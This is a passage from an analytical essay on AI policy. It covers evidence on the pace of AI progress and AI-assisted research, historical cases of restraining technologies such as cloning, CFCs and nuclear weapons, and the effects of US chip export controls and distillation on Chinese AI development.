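A more important limit is that the tasks leave out work whose results are hard to check. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In the same month, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models on millions of attempted proofs because a computer can check each one, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research idea is useful.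 Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

Data from everyday research at AI companies also show growth, but from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, which is above their March rate on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. But the tasks they completed about half the time would take a person only two to four hours, far less than 27 hours.

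At 80% reliability the gap is wider. Naam calculates that agents could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. If agents improved at real work at METR's rate, they would make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam doubts that they will, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, but a few months of data from one company aren't enough to be sure.

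### Growth that somebody pays for

Three estimates from 2024 can be used to divide the growth of AI roughly into its sources. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán found that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues found that algorithms had become 2.8 times as efficient each year, which corresponds to the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites.

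| Source of growth | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|
| More money for each training run | 2.4 |
| More compute for the money | about 1.9 |
| More efficient algorithms | 2.8 |
| All three together | about 13 |

The last row is the growth in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency with which algorithms use it. At 13-fold a year, it doubles every 3.3 months. If companies stopped increasing their spending on each run, effective compute would double every five months. If compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be eight months. These rates predate the spread of reasoning models, and effective compute is not the same as capability. But on these figures, more than half of the growth, measured in doublings, came from compute, and the largest part of that came from companies' decisions to spend more.

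Without more compute, even eight months may be too optimistic, because algorithms may improve more slowly. Ho's estimates implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but when Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations in small experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they found less than a tenfold gain. Much of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. A company whose compute had stopped growing would therefore gain less from a similar discovery. Researchers also need compute to find such improvements, which is why capability growth fell in proportion to compute growth in the forecast of time horizons under a compute slowdown.

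AI that does research could change this by supplying labour that would otherwise require people. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figures behind that finding. On Anthropic's own index, capability has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

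Training is not the only use of compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is compute for research. If AI doubles L, it pays the company to double C too, because otherwise researchers would have more ideas than they could test. Progress then doubles, with 55% of the gain coming from labour and 45% from compute. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% of the credit. If compute is scarce and gets more expensive as the company buys more, the company will add less of it, and AI's share will be higher.

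In Tadepalli's model, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46% instead of 100%. Somebody who wanted to control the pace by limiting research compute could therefore remove about half of the acceleration. This would be true even if AI also deserves credit for the extra compute, on the grounds that Anthropic would not have needed it without AI researchers. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1, and the lower the true value is, the more effect the limit would have.

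Answers from OpenAI's researchers give a rough idea of how much coding agents add to their productivity. OpenAI reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. Put into the same formula, the first answer implies that agents make researchers about a third more productive, and the second about two-thirds. Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

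METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up, but on a single task with an easily measured result.

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from adopting large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, rather than from AI researchers or extra compute. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had come on top of reasoning training, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, but each company sped up only once. METR itself allows that growth in the earlier period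 may have been unusually slow. If later adoption explains Anthropic's acceleration, the recent rate could continue for a while without further acceleration.

The dispute matters for safety policy. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The threshold applies only if AI's part in the research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is the plausible cause of the faster progress. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's accounting could look at the same acceleration and disagree.

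Companies that wanted to agree on a pace would have to agree on how to measure it. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and has published how its models' perplexity improved during pretraining, thezvi reports. The measure is simple and hard to argue with. But reasoning training comes after pretraining, so pretraining perplexity could have missed much of the acceleration since 2024.

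### Slower adoption as a brake

Even if capability keeps doubling every few months, its effects may arrive more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, adopting them, and reorganising work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

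For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and they reject the idea that AI's course is fixed. People have many chances to intervene during adoption, and most don't require a treaty. A hospital can refuse a diagnostic system until it has seen trial results, whatever other hospitals do. Companies that adopt faster may still take customers from those that wait, but a regulator can set the same rule for all of them.

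Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that technical progress has outrun many of the frameworks for adopting and governing AI, and describes robots that struggle in unstructured environments. Driverless cars have reached mass deployment, but only well over a decade after Google began its project in 2009. OpenAI's agents also had uneven results, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

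Inside AI companies, however, adoption has taken months. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. These companies can use their own new models without first persuading a hospital or redesigning someone else's factory. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere does little to restrain capability, except by reducing the revenue that pays for compute. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better methods still have to pass through the same slow stages before they change the economy. This is plausible for most industries, but in giving that answer they would concede that adoption elsewhere won't control the pace of invention.

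Slow adoption also protects people from some uses of AI less than others. A single attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, but a fix for widely used software protects only the computers whose owners have installed it. In such cases, slow adoption delays the attack less than it delays the defences that Buterin wants to speed up.

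## Technologies that were held back or redirected

Slow adoption is mostly unplanned, but governments, scientists and companies have also held technologies back on purpose or paid for alternatives to them. Records of these attempts show what happened when people tried to change a technology's course, which a growth curve does not. Most of the known examples come from collections whose compilers were looking for restraint, so what we can conclude from the examples depends on how the compilers searched.

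### Counting technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveys promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for widely varying reasons. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas thinks that moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases. Maas's longlist has about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study.

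Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts on slowing down AI lists about ten valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries seem to have slowed drastically, but she offers them as guesses. She also gives an example of unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

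AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, under which somebody must have expected to gain a lot from a technology and given it up because it would have harmed others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to investigate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three finished investigations: geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

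AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. But it is often unclear who had a strong incentive to develop the technologies that were held back. Vaccine makers, for example, would not have earned much more by finishing a covid vaccine a month or two earlier, even though society would have gained enormously. A company shows little restraint when it forgoes a benefit it could never have sold, and the essay treats this as the biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

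None of these collections can show how often restraint works. Like Merton's list of duplicate discoveries, they contain the cases somebody was looking for. The 160 cases of restraint or delay would be about a third of the total if people had seriously considered 500 tempting technologies, but less than 1% if they had considered 20,000. Maas suspects that the known cases are an undercount, because weapons that nobody built are mentioned only in footnotes, and historians may later assume that those weapons would never have worked.

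That is plausible, but the lists could also be too long. Some abandoned projects would have failed anyway, and a secret programme can be mistaken for restraint until somebody exposes it. Counting everything that nobody has made doesn't help either. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that the number of possible designs explodes as technology advances, so people will invent almost none of them. He is surely right, but most of those designs would be useless, so leaving them unmade takes no restraint.

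### Nine cases side by side

Comparing the cases is more informative than counting them, because it can suggest why some efforts lasted and others didn't. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Expected advantage | Substitutes | Can others see violations? | Who could do it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small, and decades away | Other fertility treatments | Rarely, unless someone announces a birth | Many laboratories | Stop |
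| Heritable genome editing | Modest | Embryo screening for most inherited diseases | Rarely | Many laboratories | Stop, with one known violation |
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming and quick | A nuclear-armed ally, for some countries | Often, since tests and large plants are hard to hide | Dozens of countries | First use in 1945, then limited spread |
| Nuclear power | Large but widely shared | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Yes | Dozens of countries | Delay in some countries |
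| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hardly ever | Dozens of countries | Many countries stopped, but the Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Cheap and useful in many industries | Two to five times as expensive at first | Partly, through measurements of the air | A limited number of chemical companies | Change of form |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | None | Hardly ever | Anyone with a computer | Delay, then failure |
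| Solar power | Small at first | Fossil fuels | Nothing to violate | Many companies | Change of form, through faster development |
| Mirror life | Modest and distant | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Rarely | Nobody yet | Stop, not yet tested |

Human cloning is the clearest example of a technology that was stopped. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys by a similar method. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, although the 2005 United Nations declaration against it isn't binding. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation. This seems fair, since a country that cloned its best engineers today would have to wait until the 2050s for the clones to start work.

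Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Doctors already had a simpler way to prevent the father's HIV from infecting the children, so the parents gained little from the editing. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice. But in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, so the halt may not be permanent.

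Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They urged others not to make such bacteria. This meant giving up little, because the technology was at least a decade away, no industry depended on it, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

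A scientific taboo can also end quickly. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. A pause can end with a compromise. The Guardian column *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) describes how biologists in the 1970s first banned some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, and then allowed them under safety rules. The ban was too short to hold back the industry much, and bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978.

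Nuclear weapons spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, looked weak at first. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that it lacked effective verification, and that France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. But Maas counts 31 to 38 national programmes, including some that governments only considered, and at least 22 of them have not led to an arsenal that exists today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

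The history of biological weapons shows that a public commitment to give up a technology can be false. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of workers. In 1978 the convention would probably have been counted as a successful case of restraint. The next year, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

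The American effort to restrict encryption failed more openly. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decrypt calls, but hardly anybody bought it. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and never charged him, though Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers.

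Export limits lasted longer than the chip and had more effect. Companies generally had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one of these in eight days using idle computers. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys and that attackers could exploit them. The controls never stopped strong encryption, but they made ordinary software less secure for years.

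### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and cleaned microchips. They were cheap, stable and non-toxic. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. By 1997 production and use had fallen by more than 80%.

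*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) shows that substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready, so their availability can't fully explain the success, as a determinist might claim. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but companies didn't know how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment to them. Some manufacturers began research in the late 1970s but dropped it around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no sign of regulation. The United States had banned CFCs in spray cans from 1978, but that did little to encourage research, since a pump could replace the gas.

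The treaty made the research worth paying for. A company that switched alone would have lost customers to cheaper rivals, but if all of them had to cut production, each could charge more for a substitute. Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 substitute molecules with those on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to those other chemicals. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

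Patents rose gradually, whereas they probably would have jumped if companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was certain. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985 and traced to CFCs in 1988. Public alarm doesn't seem to have driven the research, since patents rose about as much for molecules that consumers never encountered. But companies might have expected strict laws after the hole was discovered, even without a treaty.

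To deal with countries that preferred to stay out, members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened to ban products made using them. For example, a country might save 10 units a year by staying out and earn 40 by exporting refrigerators. Staying out would cost it 4 if members bought a tenth of those exports and 20 if they bought half, so it would do better to join once members bought more than a quarter. Each country that joins also makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

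These numbers are invented, but the economist Scott Barrett makes the same argument in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. He describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join. Poorer countries also got more time, and a special fund gave them technical help, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In the terms of the race models, the treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which a country benefits from joining if enough others join.

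*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how two large producers, the chemical companies DuPont and ICI, helped to shape governments' negotiating positions. They could hope to sell the replacements, so the restriction threatened their product more than their business. Chance also helped. Dugoua relates the chief American negotiator's account that President Reagan unexpectedly overruled opponents of the treaty within his own administration. Britain, the leading European opponent, happened to give up the presidency of the European Community during the talks.

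One gap in the treaty was its exemption for ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals. Negotiators expected this use to decline, but Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that the resulting leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. Some of the replacement chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them. Someone also broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists found that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

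Single years are a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest in over two decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual winds over the Antarctic, according to *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). A NASA scientist estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as many ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

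### How subsidies made solar power cheap

Governments paid people to buy solar panels before the panels were worth buying, rather than banning coal. Drago offers the resulting fall in the cost of panels as his main example of people steering technology.

A German law of 2000 guaranteed the owner of a new solar installation about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, when households paid about 14 cents for ordinary power. A one-kilowatt rooftop system in Germany produces perhaps 900 kilowatt-hours a year. Over 20 years it would therefore earn about €9,100 under the law, but would save only about €2,500 at ordinary prices. If it cost €7,000 to install, the owner would make about €2,100 with the subsidy instead of losing about €4,500, before interest. Electricity customers paid the difference through their bills.

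The larger market then reduced the cost, in line with Wright's law, by about 20% for each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 1.3 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2000 and about 40 at the end of 2010, when Germany had more than 40% of the total. That is almost five doublings, enough to cut the cost by two-thirds. By the end of 2024 the total was over 2,000 gigawatts, and at the same rate the cost would be about a tenth of its 2000 level. Actual panel prices fell further, from about $5 a watt to less than 30 cents.

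Solar panels would have become somewhat cheaper without policies to expand the market, because engineers also improved them in laboratories and borrowed methods from the chip industry. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that those policies accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Germany could lower its payments for new installations as they became cheaper, and by 2014 a new rooftop system received less than 14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

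The cost of new nuclear plants fell with each doubling of capacity until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise it, according to AI Impacts. Countries then built fewer plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. AI Impacts also says that safety oversight has made construction in the United States ten times as expensive. Restrictions that began with fears about safety thus made nuclear power uncompetitive in many places, and lifting them today would not restore the decades of lost practice.

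Unlike most restraint, developing solar power also helps even if nobody else cooperates. Germans paid for much of the early market, and countries that had paid nothing could then buy cheap panels, mostly from Chinese factories. But people have so far used solar power alongside coal instead of replacing it, and world coal use was still setting records in 2024.

### Does restraint fail when the advantage is large enough?

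Barnett and colleagues claim that bans fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can supply. Most of the nine cases can't test this claim. The benefits of cloning would come too slowly, mirror life is too far off, and parents can usually screen embryos instead of editing them. Nuclear power and CFCs had substitutes. Biological weapons were an unreliable addition to the arsenals that the major powers already had, and solar power needed help rather than restraint.

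The comparison weakens the idea that some technologies simply have substitutes and others don't. Replacements for CFCs looked far too expensive in 1981, and so did solar power. Both became competitive because governments changed what companies could earn from them. Policy therefore helped create the substitutes that a determinist might cite as a reason to set these cases aside.

That leaves nuclear weapons and strong encryption. The controls on encryption collapsed, which fits the claim, but there are at least two possible explanations: strong encryption was very valuable to anyone doing business online, and anyone could copy the software in seconds. Nuclear weapons offered a threatened country an even greater advantage, yet restraint has held up much better for them. A likely reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Nielsen points out that at least two people outside any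 weapons programme have worked out plausible bomb designs, and that the bottleneck is the material, which the nuclear powers still control fairly well. So how easily a technology spreads may matter as much as how valuable it is.

A determinist can reply, with good reason, that every great power of the period got the bomb (the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964). Many of the countries that went without had a nuclear-armed ally, a partial substitute that existed only because another country had built the bomb. There seems to be no clear case in which all the great powers knew how to build a decisive weapon and none of them built it.

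A large advantage may be enough to make restraint fail, but it is not necessary. Biological weapons offered no overwhelming advantage, and restraint still failed because the Soviet Union could cheat for years without being caught.

The sample is also tiny. Barnett and colleagues add Britain's ban on exporting machinery and the Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press. If those two and encryption count as failures, and nuclear weapons are set aside as a mixed result, restraint has failed all three times. But if restraint had an even chance of working each time, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight. The record supports the narrower conclusion that governments have limited who gets a decisive technology, and how soon, but have not kept it from everybody. Such limits would be useful if the danger from AI grows with the number of developers, but of little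 use if a single developer is enough to create it.

### What AI has in common with these cases

AI resembles nuclear weapons in its dependence on hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. AI Impacts expects the experience of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems need large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track. Because chips are scarce, members of an agreement could also adopt trade rules like those of the Montreal Protocol and refuse to sell chips to countries that haven't joined.

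But enriched uranium has few customers, while almost every industry buys chips. A data centre training a new model can also be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. And the amount of material needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI performance would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years if it kept halving every eight months. By then, a small company might be able to exceed a limit that only a large data centre could exceed today.

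A finished AI model, like encryption software, is a file, and no government can recall every copy once a developer has published it or a thief has copied it. Controls are most likely to work before a company trains the model or while it keeps the file secure. Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies for AI Impacts, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation prevents innovation much more easily than it prevents the spread of something that already exists. He also doubts that rivals always benefit when a leading country is cautious. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West.

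AI has little in common with cloning or mirror life. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names three features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: slow development with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. An unfinished mirror bacterium earns nothing, whereas each new AI model brings in money that helps pay for the next. Of the three features, public aversion is the most likely to change.

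People may also be able to tolerate fewer violations with AI than with earlier technologies. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a regulator who prevents most accidents prevents most of the harm. The ozone layer can survive some illegal CFC emissions. If one uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm, controls that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol would not be enough.

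Solar power is the most encouraging precedent for choosing the direction of AI. A government or a large donor could promise to buy secure software, air filters or tools for checking AI systems at prices that make them worth developing, as Germany did with rooftop solar electricity. Companies would get better at making them with practice, and other countries could use the results without signing an agreement. But these products would not replace the most powerful AI systems, just as solar panels have not replaced coal.

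## Attempts to slow or redirect AI itself

Governments and companies have already tried to slow or steer AI. Their attempts are natural experiments, meaning events outside a researcher's control that change conditions for some people but not others. Judging what an attempt achieved requires estimating what would have happened without it, and some of those estimates are much better than others.

### Chip controls and China's hardware

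The longest-running attempt is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. It aims to hold back a rival rather than AI in general, but it is a good test of whether outsiders can slow determined developers. Sales of Nvidia's H100 chip to China have required an American export licence since 2022. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and American rules have banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024.

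China has far less computing capacity than the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, but it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI inferred Horinger's power use from cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated its number of chips partly from Huawei's sales.

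Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power. With those chips and its present power supply, Horinger would still have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. The rest of the gap comes from Horinger's smaller size. A national electricity shortage probably doesn't explain that, since China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States.

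It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. Part of this year's shortage also comes from Beijing's own choice. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect Chinese chipmakers.

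The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, which suggests how much open trade could have added. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would be about 37 times Horinger's present capacity. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $90 billion, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a likely outcome.

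### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

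The measured gap depends heavily on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train towards published questions, even unintentionally, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

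When progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. A developer seven months behind had half the leader's time horizon at METR's earlier doubling rate, but has only about a quarter at the recent rate.

### Distillation as the missing explanation

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the best available estimate of why Chinese models are so close to American ones. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute, the Institute for Progress calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It attributes most of the difference between that figure and the smaller observed gap to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of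 a better one.

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth about 3.25 months. If R is American compute divided by Chinese compute, the lead from compute alone is

3.25 × log₂(R)

The Institute for Progress thinks distillation recovers about half of it. Both figures are rough, but if they held at other ratios, the leads would be as follows.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half |
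|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 16 (the present estimate) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.6 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

If Chinese laboratories would have had four times as much compute without the controls, the controls have added a little over three months to their lag. Nobody knows whether the true multiple is four, but a delay of a few months seems more plausible than no delay or one of several years.

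The evidence for distillation is fairly direct. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills, others can distil them from that developer. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses, says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture.

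Anthropic considers the controls "incredibly successful" and credits Chinese progress to talent, loopholes and distillation. It competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this account. But the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, who has the opposite interest, also describes a serious compute shortage. He said that serving customers takes up most of Alibaba's compute and leaves little for risky long-term research, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

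### Two new restrictions at once

A better test began this autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data from it, though the company may lose 5–7% of its revenue as a result. On 19 November, an American rule took effect that requires licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power (roughly 750 H100s or more) to Chinese companies.

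The two restrictions came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests looking at which releases are delayed. Distilled data mostly helps with post-training, which refines an existing model, so losing it should delay intermediate releases first. Losing compute should delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

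Early reports fit this only partly. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The computing rule was too new to explain much of that delay, though it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its foreign compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

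These are forecasts, partly from anonymous insiders, and developers are already looking for ways around the restrictions. Moonshot has sought computing power in Europe and started distilling Google's and Meta's models. Developers may have found a way around controls in Malaysia too. After the country began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, but Chinese companies could still rent servers that stayed in Malaysia. In 2025, four engineers flew there from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented machines.

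Chinese chips could eventually make the controls pointless. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable fast memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures implies that Nvidia's lead in total computing power would fall from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. At that pace, Chinese chips will not replace foreign ones this decade, although Chan thinks the restrictions will make Chinese developers less vulnerable in the long run.

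### Would China overtake a slower America?

Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise developers associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This assumes Chinese developers would keep their present speed. If they depend heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept developing models at full speed but released each one six months later, distillers would also have to wait six months, and the real gap might not shrink. By the arithmetic in the table, halving American research compute would shorten the 6.5-month lead by less than two months, while cutting that compute by nine-tenths would reduce the lead to about one month.

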